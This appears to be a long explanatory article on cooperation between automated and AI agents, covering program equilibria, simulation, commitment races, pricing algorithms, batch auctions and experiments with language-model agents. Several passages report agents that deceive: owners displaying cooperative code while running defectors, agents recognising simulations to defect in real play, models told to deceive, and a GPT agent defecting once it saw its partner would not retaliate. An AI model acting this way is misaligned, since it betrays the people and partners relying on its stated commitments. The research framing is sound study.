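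*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that if one owner submits an ε-grounded program and the other submits a proof-based FairBot, the two programs cooperate and are in equilibrium.

### How long does simulation take?

A chain contains 1/ε runs on average, counting the original, so a smaller ε gives more protection but takes longer. With ε = 1/5, the average is five runs, and about one chain in a thousand has more than 31. If each run takes a microsecond, simulation does not noticeably slow a shop's reactions, but it is far too slow for trading firms that respond within 43 nanoseconds.

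Language models are slower. Suppose each run takes 1.3 seconds, which is how long GPT-6 Sol took to begin a short answer in Epoch AI's test. Two agents that simulate each other at the same time then need 9.4 seconds on average before both have decided. If they earn nothing while they wait, each loses 1.6 of the 10 points available in a one-minute interaction. If they instead watched each other with a lag of 1.3 seconds, a last-moment defection would gain only 0.17 points. Simulation is therefore a poor substitute for watching when payoffs accumulate gradually. It makes more sense before a single large transaction, when watching would reveal a defection too late to respond.

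### What can simulation support?

With more than two agents, the number of simulations can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues note that if each of three programs simulates the other two with probability 1 − ε, each run starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, or 1.6 when ε = 1/5.

Their solution gives all programs access to the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If there are none, it acts without simulating anything. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence. Each simulated program therefore has a smaller count, so the process must end. The programs can also respond to a whole series of simulated moves, not only the last one. Many of the simulations are duplicates, so storing their results keeps the expected running time finite.

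Cooper and colleagues proved a full folk theorem for simulation with shared random numbers. It shows that simulation can support any feasible payoffs that give every agent more than it can secure alone, including those that require the agents to coordinate their random choices. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't support all of them. In one of their examples, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A pirate who runs off gets 14, though only two can do so successfully. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. Pirate 1 can run off with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same in all the simulations. The others detect this at most three-quarters of the time, and whether they detect it is independent of whether pirate 1 actually runs off. Whether they respond by running off or by hiring lawyers, pirate 1 averages more than 10, so full cooperation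 isn't an equilibrium.

Simulating another agent more than once can encourage cooperation in some games. Suppose agent 1 can keep 3 dollars or send them to agent 2, in which case they double to 6. Agent 2 can then keep everything or return 4. If agent 1 simulates agent 2 once and sends the money only if the simulation returns 4, agent 2 does best by keeping everything a quarter of the time. It then averages 2.25 dollars, instead of the 2 it would get by always returning 4. If agent 1 runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return 4, any chance of keeping everything lowers agent 2's average below 2 dollars.

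### Secrets and the cost of checking

So far, the agents have known each other's payoffs. DiGiovanni and Clifton consider agents with private information, such as two countries on the brink of war. Country 2 could avoid a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. Country 2 may therefore refuse inspection, and the countries may fight even though both would prefer a settlement.

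Conditional disclosure removes this problem. Country 2 commits to revealing its information only if country 1's commitment device discloses in return and sticks to the settlement. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that agents with such devices can reach any feasible payoffs that give each agent at least what it could get while the others punish it and keep their information secret. This includes every efficient outcome. They also showed how to build the devices from ε-grounded programs. The theorem requires that agents can withhold information but can't fake it, which is a strong assumption for information an inspector can't verify.

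Transparency can also be one-sided and expensive. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which Alice considers letting a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, the company takes $150,000 and she loses all her savings. Alice would walk away if she had no way to check the AI, but she can pay $7,000 to simulate it first. There is then an equilibrium in which the company has the AI defect 7% of the time and Alice simulates it five times out of six. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

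If the simulation cost only 1,000 dollars, the AI would defect only 1% of the time, but Alice would run the simulation just as often. She has to check at the rate that makes the company indifferent between honesty and theft, and that rate doesn't depend on what the simulation costs. Above 20,000 dollars, the simulation is too expensive to help, and she walks away again.

Simulation can also hurt both sides. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, two partners can earn 100 each from a joint project, and one of them then protects the profits with a password. If the other can simulate the password holder, it can learn the password and steal the money. The password holder foresees this and refuses to start the project, so each loses the 100 it would have earned without simulation.

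### Language models as readers and authors

Language models can read code without formal proofs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or descriptive class names, and 84% when every name was gibberish. Much stronger models have appeared since.

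An accuracy of 88% would be enough for cooperation in the running example if mistakes were random. Suppose each agent cooperates if it judges the other to be a conditional cooperator, and each judgment is independently right 88% of the time. An honest conditional cooperator averages 9.7, while a program that always defects averages 5.7. Deliberate deception is a more serious problem than random mistakes. These strategies came from a research library, but an opponent could write code specifically to fool the reader.

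Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the model Kimi-K2 write programs. In each of ten stages, two agents saw the code the other had used in the previous stage, then wrote programs to play ten rounds. Some agents had instructions to cooperate without exploiting anyone, some to deceive when useful, and others just to maximize their payoff. The deceptive agents did not clearly outperform their opponents. When the researchers used the results to simulate an evolving population, both cooperative and deceptive agents could persist in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated game of collecting coins, the plain payoff maximizers took over.

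The programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less later. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple rules similar to tit for tat. This makes sense, because ten rounds give a program time to respond to what its opponent does. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about one-shot interactions, where reading code matters most.

Glass uses plain-language descriptions of strategies instead of code. In this game, one player reads a description of the other's strategy, then either splits a sum equally or keeps it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, applied the descriptions to make each decision. "Mirror", which shares if and only if the other would share with it, won a tournament of nine strategies. "Selfish", which never shares, came last. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 agreed with Opus on 97.5% and 96.3% of decisions, so the result doesn't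 depend much on which model interprets the text.

When Mirror met itself, the model chose to share, though mutual refusal would have been equally consistent. Glass attributes this choice to the model, not to the strategy, so agents that rely on such an interpreter depend on its inclination to cooperate. Sharing also required little sacrifice, because receiving one share made up for giving about five. In the running example, by contrast, the other agent's cooperation raises a cooperator's payoff by 10, while cooperating in return lowers it by 8.

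### Is the displayed code the code that runs?

All of this assumes that an agent runs the program it displays. Kovařík and colleagues warn that an owner could supply fake source code or change the real code after sharing it. In the running example, an owner who displays a cooperative program but secretly runs a defector earns 18. Even an imperfect check can deter this. If the check exposes a share d of such swaps before the partner acts, cheating earns 18(1 − d) + 4d on average, which is no better than honesty if d is at least 4/7. Tamper-resistant hardware or a smart contract might provide such a check.

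Neural networks are harder to check, because a partner that sees an agent's actual weights might still learn little from them. Hadfield and Koh describe language models as systems of hundreds of billions of parameters whose workings remain largely mysterious. Lin and colleagues note that rearranging a network's internal units changes the list of weights without changing what the network does, so comparing weights isn't a reliable test of similarity. They propose that agents act through readable programs instead. They had o4-mini write such programs in response to a partner's code, and the agents quickly found the best outcome in three simple coordination games. But both players wanted the same outcome in those games, so neither had a reason to mislead the other. A readable program also commits an agent only if the network behind it can't override the program.

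An agent can simulate another agent's network by running it, without understanding how it works. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, memory and tools, so a faithful simulation needs all of these, and the owner may want to keep some of them private. The simulated agent must also be unable to tell that it is in a simulation. For example, suppose an ε-grounded program uses ε = 1/10, which is below the bound of 1/5. An opponent that recognizes more than one in nine simulations, and cooperates whenever it recognizes one, can profit by occasionally defecting in the real game.

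Testing an agent on a fixed set of sample situations has the same weakness, because its owner can still make it defect in any situation the tests leave out. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each owner can always substitute a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other side, the equilibria without randomization produce only the outcomes of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

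For reading code to be safer than watching actions, the program must also stay fixed until the payoffs are settled. If an owner can replace its program at any time, a partner that rereads the code every 10 seconds is no safer than one that checks the agent's actions that often. A platform could keep the programs fixed by accepting both at the same time, locking them and running them itself, but the agents would then have to trust the platform.

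## Who gains when one agent reacts or commits first?

If a platform locks both agents' programs at the same moment, neither agent moves first. Otherwise, one agent may commit before the other does or respond faster than the other can, and these two advantages put it in opposite roles. Committing first makes an agent the leader, because the other agent sees its choice and adapts to it, while being able to change its action at any time makes an agent the follower.

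Whether it is better to commit first or second depends on the game. Suppose two agents each choose one of two contracts, worth 10 and 4, and both get nothing if they choose the same one. The agent that first visibly binds itself to the larger contract gets 10 and leaves 4 for the other. But if an attacker picks one of two servers to attack and a defender picks one to guard, whoever chooses second can see the other's choice and win.

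Reacting quickly can therefore hurt an agent. If agent A can't change its choice of contract for an hour and agent B can change its own within a millisecond, A takes the larger contract and B's best response is to take the smaller one. B's speed helps here only if B uses it to bind itself before A chooses.

### When changing course becomes expensive

These examples simply assume that one agent can commit first. Caruana and Einav (2008), in *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, derive who commits first from the cost of changing one's mind. Their main example is a market that opens on a fixed date. An established firm decides whether to fight a newcomer, for instance by building extra capacity, and the newcomer decides whether to enter:

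| | Newcomer enters | Newcomer stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Established firm fights** | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| **Established firm doesn't fight** | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

If the newcomer could commit first, it would enter, and the established firm would accept a payoff of 5 rather than fight and get 2. If the established firm could first commit to fighting any entry, the newcomer would stay out and the established firm would get 10.

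In the model, neither firm has this privilege. Both announce plans from time 0, and the market opens at time 20. They take turns, one every hundredth of a unit of time, and can change their plans at any turn. The first announcement is free, but a change at time t costs t. Only the final plans and the costs of changing them affect payoffs. Backward induction gives the result:

- After time 10, no change is worthwhile, because the most that any firm can gain from one is 10.
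- Between times 5 and 10, a newcomer that faces a fight still leaves, since this saves it 10. No other change is worth its cost.
- Just before time 5, an established firm that has so far tolerated a newcomer can start to fight at a cost of slightly less than 5. The newcomer then leaves, and the established firm ends up with slightly more than the 5 it would otherwise have had.
- The newcomer foresees this and never enters. The established firm never has to fight, and gets 12.

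The established firm wins because it has less to gain from backing down. Once it is fighting a newcomer, it would gain only 3 by stopping, so it is committed to the fight from time 3 onwards. Leaving is still worthwhile for the newcomer until time 10. If the newcomer lost 2 from a fight instead of 10, it would be committed to staying first, at time 2, and the established firm would have to tolerate the newcomer.

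Caruana and Einav proved that with two players, the result almost never depends on who moves when, provided that both can revise their plans often enough. With three or more players, it can. They also found that a player may deliberately stick with a bad plan for a while. In one of their games, the first player starts with an action that is worse for it whatever the second player does, and switches only once responding is no longer worthwhile for the second player. The first player loses 7 by switching but ends up with 6 instead of 1. This works because only the final actions earn anything. If payoffs accrued throughout the game, the first player would lose too much while it waited.

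If changes stayed free until the end, the announcements wouldn't matter, because each firm would choose its last action without regard to what it had announced. An agent that can reverse itself instantly and at no cost has therefore committed to nothing. But the cost of reversing doesn't have to be prohibitive. Li and Xiong's *The Strength of Weak Commitments* studies manufacturers that announce a product's price before they make it. They can still change the price, possibly at a cost, but the announcement helps them get better deals from their suppliers. Software agents usually pay nothing to change their plans, so a platform could make their announcements more credible by charging a cancellation fee that rises towards the deadline.

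### Raising prices without an agreement

In price competition, both firms gain when one leads and the other follows, but the follower gains more. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* explains this with an example. Two firms sell similar products that cost nothing to make, and each sells 1 − p + q units, where p is its own price and q is its rival's. Given q, a firm earns the most by charging (1 + q)/2. If both set their prices at the same time, each charges 1 and earns 1.

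Suppose instead that firm 1 sets its price once a week and firm 2 can respond immediately. Firm 1 knows that if it charges p, firm 2 will charge its best response, (1 + p)/2, so firm 1 expects to earn p(1.5 − 0.5p). It earns the most by charging 1.5, and firm 2 then charges 1.25. Firm 1 earns 1.125 and firm 2 earns 1.5625. Customers pay more, although the firms have no agreement and neither punishes the other. Firm 1 keeps its price high because it expects firm 2 to respond to a cut with a cut of its own.

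This gives firms a reason to differ in speed. If firm 2 can respond only halfway through the week, firm 1 earns 1.08 and firm 2 earns 1.21. If firm 1 then catches up, both go back to earning 1. According to *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, a firm in a slow market would give up as much as 21% of its profit to become faster than its rival, while a firm in a fast market would give up 8% to become slower.

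The retailers' prices fit this pattern. For identical products, the retailer that updated its prices daily charged about 10% more than the fastest retailer, and the two that updated weekly charged about 30% more. The fast retailers also seemed to respond to the slow ones. When one of the weekly retailers changed a product's price, the fastest retailer changed its own price for that product 0.8 more times than usual over the next 72 hours. Shipping costs don't explain most of the price differences, but differences between the retailers' customers might explain some of them. In a simulation fitted to the data, unequal speed and automatic responses raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10% compared with a market in which all five retailers set prices simultaneously.

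Firms with equal speed can also raise prices if each commits to a pricing rule. Suppose each firm's software charges 1 + q/3 when its rival charges q. Both prices then settle at 1.5, which maximizes the firms' joint profit, and each firm earns 1.5. If one firm cuts its price by 30 cents, the other's software cuts by 10 cents, which is just enough to make the first cut unprofitable. This works only if neither firm can rewrite its rule in the meantime. A firm that could treat its rival's price of 1.5 as fixed would charge 1.25 and earn 1.5625.

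Other rules support other prices, including low ones, so the model doesn't predict a single outcome. If the rules are badly chosen, prices may never settle. One bookseller on Amazon set its price at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, and the book's price reached nearly $24 million.

### Combining speed with commitment

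Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, separate the effect of speed from that of commitment. One firm has a pricing algorithm. The other sets its price once per period and cares only about its profit in that period, which rules out ordinary collusion. In their example, with slightly different demand from the one above, the results are:

| What the algorithm provides | Price: algorithm's owner | Price: rival | Profit: algorithm's owner | Profit: rival |
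|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Instant response only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| Full collusion, for comparison | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The algorithm's owner becomes the leader if its only advantage is commitment, and the follower if its only advantage is speed. Either advantage alone raises its profit by less than 10%, but together they raise it by 61%. With both, the algorithm charges 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15, and immediately switches to its best response if the rival charges anything else. The rival can earn at most 0.76 by deviating, the same as it earns by charging 2.15, so it charges 2.15.

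The algorithm must respond quickly so that the rival can't profit from a price cut in the meantime. Its owner must also commit to the algorithm, because the owner is tempted to undercut the rival too. If the rival charged 2.15, the owner could charge 1.38 and earn 1.44, and a rival that expected this would not charge 2.15.

Customers can be worse off than under full collusion. Brown and MacKay also consider a rival that doesn't understand the algorithm, sees only its own profit, and adjusts its price by trial and error. This rival still learns to keep its price high, because the algorithm cuts its price whenever the rival does, so the rival gains few customers from its price cuts. But in the model, only one firm has an algorithm. If both could commit to such rules, each would want to be the one that dictates the other's price.

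### A retailer that lost sight of its rivals

An Australian antitrust case is unusually direct evidence that being slow can act as a commitment. Five petrol retailers shared their stations' prices every 15 or 30 minutes through a company called Informed Sources. The competition authority suspected that this helped them coordinate price increases and took them to court in 2014. According to the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026), Coles agreed in a settlement to leave the service for five years. The other four stayed and could still see Coles's prices, because Informed Sources sent people out to record them.

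Coles could no longer follow its rivals closely, and it changed its prices less often. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that Coles's margin rose by 5.9 cents per litre and its rivals' margins by 3.4 cents, increases of around 50%. Coles lost a third of its market share and its daily profit rose by only 4%, while its rivals' profits rose by 38% to 77%. This is what the pricing model predicts when one firm becomes the slow leader. The airlines' shared fare system suggests that prices can also rise when every firm can quickly see its rivals' fares. A regulator that wants lower prices can't assume that less information is better, because the effect also depends on which firms lose it.

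### Racing to commit

An agent that commits first can gain so much that others will try to commit even earlier. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called this a commitment race in 2019. Suppose two agents can share 10 if their demands add up to no more than 10, and otherwise both get nothing. If one is already bound to demand 9, the other does better by accepting 1 than by getting nothing. Each agent therefore wants to bind itself first. It also has a reason to commit before learning what the other has done, because once it knows the other is bound to demand 9, it will want to give in.

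Suppose two agents are dividing 10. Each either commits blindly to demanding 9, or waits and responds to what it sees. A waiting agent accepts the 1 left by an agent that commits, and two waiting agents split the 10 evenly. In one equilibrium, each agent commits with a probability of 80%. Committing then earns 9 one time in five, or 1.8 on average, and waiting earns the same average. In 64% of cases both agents commit and get nothing. There are two other equilibria, in which one agent always commits and the other always waits, but the agents cannot tell which of them should wait. They lose much less when the demands are smaller. If the agents can commit only to demanding 6, each does so 20% of the time, both commit in 4% of cases, and they average 4.8 each.

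Fast agents are more likely to commit blindly, because both can bind themselves before either learns that the other has. Better reasoning doesn't necessarily help. An agent that can predict the other's demand is in the same position as one that has seen it, so it may prefer to commit before thinking about the other agent at all.

One reply is that agents shouldn't reward such commitments. Suppose two agents are dividing 10, and one considers an even split fair. It can accept any demand d above 5 with a probability just below 5/d, so it accepts a demand for 6 slightly less than five times in six. The agent making the demand then averages just under 5 whatever it demands above 5, so it gains nothing by asking for more than half, however early it commits.

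This policy works only if the other agent can foresee it. An agent that committed to demanding 9 before it knew whom it would meet will still demand 9, and in nearly half of these encounters neither side will get anything. Whether agents make this commitment depends on how they expect partners to respond. If some partners always give in and the rest never do, demanding 9 beats an even split only when more than five-ninths give in. As more agents become known to refuse, there is less reason to race to commit first. But an agent that refuses unfair demands can clash with one that has a different idea of what is fair.

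In a 2026 model of bargaining between AI agents, the agents can partly commit themselves before they bargain, for example by ruling out any share below half. They can also choose whether to learn about each other's commitments, and they can take time to think or to develop better ways of committing. Bargaining starts once each agent knows the other's program, and each program's demands can depend on the other program. In this model, an agent might have reason to refuse messages for a while. If Bob's early demand can influence Alice only when she knows about it, she can remove his reason for making it by visibly cutting herself off until she has committed to a better program. But Bob can do the same, and then they may clash. The model assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information, but not that the agents reach an equilibrium.

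Agents can also agree in advance on a milder result for clashes, but this weakens the deterrent against committing. In the game with demands for 9, suppose each agent gets 1.5 after a clash instead of nothing. Committing is then better whatever the other agent does, so both always commit and each gets 1.5, less than the 1.8 they averaged before. A milder result that gives each agent 4 would leave both better off than they were without the agreement. Such agreements are safest when they don't change what the agents demand.

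The agents' owners can also start a race. Hadfield and Koh point out that negotiators benefit from sending a representative who is less eager to reach a deal, and that owners may be able to choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely than a human representative's. If every owner chooses a stubborn agent, they may lose deals that would have benefited them all.

### Auctions ten times a second

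On stock exchanges, firms run a different race, to respond first. Most exchanges process orders continuously, one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a firm offers to sell a share at 100 and news then raises its value to 101. The firm tries to cancel its offer while others try to buy at the old price. If ten equally fast firms race, including the seller, the seller wins only one time in ten. It has to recover its losses by charging all its customers more.

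Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race on the design of the market and propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a tenth of a second, for example, and then execute them together at a single price. A 2013 version of the paper uses exchange data to show that prices that move together over periods people can perceive stop doing so over very short ones. Continuous trading creates races because a firm can profit by trading at the price that hasn't moved yet. The presentation *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate* describes the total value of these opportunities as roughly constant, however much firms spend on speed.

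This grid removes most of the advantage of being slightly faster. If one firm responds to news 10 microseconds sooner than another, it wins every race between them in a continuous market. With an auction every tenth of a second, its lead matters only when the news arrives in the 10-microsecond window in which the faster firm can still reach the next auction but the slower firm can't, which happens for one piece of news in 10,000. Otherwise, both orders reach the same auction. If several firms want to buy the share at 100, they have to outbid one another, and the price rises towards 101. In a letter to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, Budish and colleagues add that continuous markets are designed as if computers were infinitely fast, while batch auctions allow for the limits of real ones.

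In March 2020, the Taiwan Stock Exchange switched the other way, from batch auctions to continuous trading. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, found that firms offering to trade lost more to better-informed traders after the switch, as the theory predicts. They also found that trading costs rose and fewer shares were on offer at the displayed prices. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports that the volume of waiting orders more than doubled, with a four- to fivefold rise for the most heavily traded stocks, and that the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed.

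Citadel Securities is one of the largest high-speed trading firms and has a commercial interest in continuous trading, so the academic study deserves more weight. But Taiwan's exchange switched just as the pandemic was disrupting stock markets, so any estimate depends heavily on how the researchers separate the effects of the switch from those of the pandemic. Taiwan is also only one case.

A shared grid could help in some other markets too. In the first pricing model above, prices return to the competitive level when both firms update equally often, so a shopping platform could lower prices by giving every seller the same update times. But Brown and MacKay show that a platform that favours its sellers' profits has an incentive to let some of them respond faster than others. Equal update times also wouldn't stop sellers from keeping prices high with rules that depend on each other's prices.

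Batching doesn't end commitment races, because two agents that commit in the same batch can't see each other's demands. In the game of dividing 10, both may demand 9 and get nothing. To prevent this, the platform would also have to check each batch for incompatible commitments and return them before they took effect. Even then, an agent that expected a second chance would have less reason to make a modest demand in the first batch.

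## Do today's AI agents cooperate under delays, contracts and mediators?

Researchers at the University of Tokyo have tested whether a longer reaction lag leads language-model agents to defect, as the theory predicts. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, published in February 2026, pairs of agents played a one-minute prisoner's dilemma in which every change of action took effect after a delay. The researchers ran the experiment with GPT-5-mini and with Claude Sonnet 4.

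Each agent chose an action once per simulated second. It earned 3 when both cooperated, 1 when both defected and 5 when it defected against a cooperator. A change of action took effect after a delay of 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 seconds, the same for both agents, and the partner noticed the change only then. The partner's response was delayed by the same amount, so a defector could exploit a cooperator for at least one full delay.

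The researchers told the agents how long the delay was and instructed them to maximize their own reward, but said nothing about exploiting the delay. They also gave all the agents the same personality, which was highly agreeable and anxious but not conscientious.

With both models, mutual cooperation was much less common at delays of 5 and 10 seconds than with no delay, but partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. Exploitation followed the opposite pattern, and mutual defection hardly changed. In one trial with a 5-second delay, an agent noticed that its partner had not retaliated against a defection. It concluded that this "indicates patience and willingness to maintain mutual cooperation", and chose to defect.

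The theory predicts the fall in cooperation but not the recovery. If a lone cooperator earns nothing, Friedman and Oprea's formula for people predicts 70% cooperation with a 5-second delay, 41% with 10 seconds and none with 20. The Tokyo researchers think cooperation recovered because their agents played roughly tit for tat. A defection could start a chain of exploitation and counter-exploitation, which developed more slowly when the delay was long. A simple model reproduced the pattern with agents that played tit for tat 80% or 90% of the time and otherwise defected with a probability proportional to the delay.

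The one-minute trials may be too short to show the full effect of long delays, which may explain much of the recovery. With a 20-second delay, a defection can't take effect before second 20 or the retaliation before second 40, and a reply to that would arrive only as the trial ends. With a 5-second delay, there is time for about ten replies. Cooperation at long delays might therefore keep falling in a longer game. The study also ran only ten trials for each delay and model, and measured cooperation only in the last 20 seconds. Because the clock was simulated, the models' thinking time didn't count.

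### When the clock keeps running

In Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*, thinking time does count. They built a shooting game that continues while the agents decide what to do. In its cooperative version, four agents collect coins while gun turrets fire at them. The researchers switched the models' reasoning off and compared a version that waits for every agent with versions that advance every 250 or 40 milliseconds. A score of 1 is the maximum:

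| Agent | Median response time | Game waits | 250 ms steps | 40 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 0.2 s | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Rule-based program | almost none | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

When the game kept running while the models generated their responses, a simple program with fixed rules beat every language model at this task. Qwen-3.5 27B also overtook the two stronger but slower models.

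However, this result mostly reflects the agents' slowness, not their willingness to cooperate. The four agents had the same goal, so none had a reason to defect. Gemini-3.1 Pro's score also fell from 0.93 to 0.16 when it played alone. The game's controls made the problem worse because a character stood still whenever its model had no new action ready. Gemini took 3.2 seconds to respond, so its character acted in only about one of every 81 steps, each lasting 40 milliseconds.

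A different design can reduce this problem. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026), a model plans in the background (for example, to turn right until it is aiming at an enemy) while a quicker routine chooses the action for each frame. With this design, existing models could play two single-player scenarios from the game Doom without further training. An agent that must punish defections could work the same way, with a slow model choosing the rule and a fast program applying it.

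Agents can also fail because they lose track of time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. Each message used as much time as a person would take to say it. With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the pairs reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they were told the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when they also saw the remaining time at every turn. When the limit was five messages rather than minutes, 99% reached a deal. Negotiations in the 4% condition averaged 6.7 messages, so the pairs had enough turns to agree.

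Telling the agents at every turn to act with urgency worked even better than showing them a countdown. In follow-up tests in May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues instructed the agents to estimate the remaining time. This raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 2% to 36% for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, but GPT-5-mini did slightly worse with this instruction. GPT-5's negotiations averaged only 2.5 messages because it produced about 1,800 tokens of reasoning per message.

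Poor timekeeping could even help conditional cooperation, because an agent that doesn't know how close the end is can't time a last-moment defection. But giving the agent a clock would remove this protection.

Speed also matters when agents choose whom to deal with. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In one scenario, even GPT-4.1, one of the least biased models, chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. Sellers facing such customers have more reason to respond quickly than to offer better terms.

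Language models can manage some of the timing of a conversation. In *Time to Talk* (2025), an agent playing the party game Mafia with people decided when to speak, and its timing resembled theirs. But talking doesn't necessarily help agents work together. In *CooperBench* (2026), agents built on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 wrote software in parallel. Exchanging messages reduced conflicts between their code changes but didn't significantly raise their success rate. Many messages were repetitive or false, and many questions went unanswered.

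### How outside enforcement works

When agents can't respond to a defection in time, an outside party can still make it unprofitable. A contract does this by moving money between the agents according to what they did. Suppose that in the one-shot running example, a lone defector must pay the cooperator an amount t:

- An agent facing a cooperator earns 10 by cooperating and 18 − t by defecting. Cooperation is better if t is above 8.
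- An agent facing a defector earns t by cooperating and 4 by defecting. Cooperation is better if t is above 4.

Any transfer above 8 meets both conditions, so cooperation is then the best choice whatever the other agent does. With a transfer of 9, the payoffs are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 10, 10 | 9, 9 |
| **Agent defects** | 9, 9 | 4, 4 |

The transfer shouldn't exceed 10. With a transfer of 12, for example, an agent would earn more when its partner defected than when both cooperated, so it would have reason to provoke defections or report ones that never happened.

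Both agents gain by signing, because each expects 10 with the contract and 4 without it. But whoever enforces the contract must know what the agents agreed to. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a test in which language-model agents negotiate contracts in different forms, from ordinary language to program code. Code is less ambiguous, but exceptions are easier to cover in ordinary language.

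A contract can deter defection even when the penalty is collected late. If payoffs accumulate over time, the lone defector can owe 9 for every minute of defection, and a payment collected a week later deters it almost as well as an immediate one. This requires an accurate record and a defector that can still pay, so agents that don't trust each other might leave deposits with the enforcer.

A mediator plays on behalf of the agents that delegate to it. Suppose it announces that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. If its partner delegates, an agent gets 10 by delegating and at most 4 by not delegating. If its partner doesn't delegate, the agent gets the same payoff by delegating as by defecting itself. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and sometimes better, and it involves no payments. But the agents must trust the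 mediator to follow its announced rule.

The mediator doesn't have to punish an agent that stays out. In the simulated market of *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), agents vote on what their mediator should do when only one side of a trade delegates. Cancelling the trade protects the agent that delegated from exploitation, but it may discourage agents from using the mediator, because they lose the trade whenever the other side doesn't delegate.

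A smart contract carries out its terms automatically once a shared ledger confirms the relevant entries. If the agents' actions have to go through the ledger, its confirmation time becomes part of their reaction lag. When confirmation takes 10 seconds, even agents that decide within a millisecond need at least 10 seconds to stop a defector. In the one-minute version of the running example, a last-moment defection gains 1.33 with this delay, compared with about 0.0001 if the agents could respond within a millisecond. A smart contract that only settles payments afterwards doesn't add this delay.

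The ledger also gives power to whoever decides the order of its entries. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues explain in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) that this party can see what others have submitted, simulate the result, and insert its own transaction just before or after theirs. It could therefore always win a race to commit first.

A smart contract can also execute correctly on false information, for example by paying for a delivery that someone falsely reported. Sun and colleagues describe cryptographic methods for proving that an agent's decision came from a particular neural network. In 2023, these methods worked only for small networks, about the size of GPT-2, and made them 10 to 20 times slower. A fast agent would lose much of its speed if it had to prove each decision before acting.

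### Which mechanism worked best?

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of these mechanisms. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told each agent to maximize its own points and had every model play with every other.

The agents played four games. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, there was a three-player game about contributing to a common pot and a trust game in which one player invests with another who may keep the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other. The agents played each game in several forms:

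- Under repetition, two agents kept meeting, with an 80% chance of another round after each one.
- Under reputation, agents changed partners every round but saw their new partner's recent record. In one version, they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- With mediators and contracts, each agent proposed a design, all agents voted, and the winning design applied to a single round. Agents could still refuse to delegate or sign.

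The table gives average payoffs, rescaled so that universal defection is 0% and full cooperation is 100%:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Common pot | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, longer record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
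| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o nearly always defected. Contracts worked best on average, followed by mediators. Repetition was the best mechanism in the trust game but did poorly with the common pot and in the traveller's dilemma, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round.

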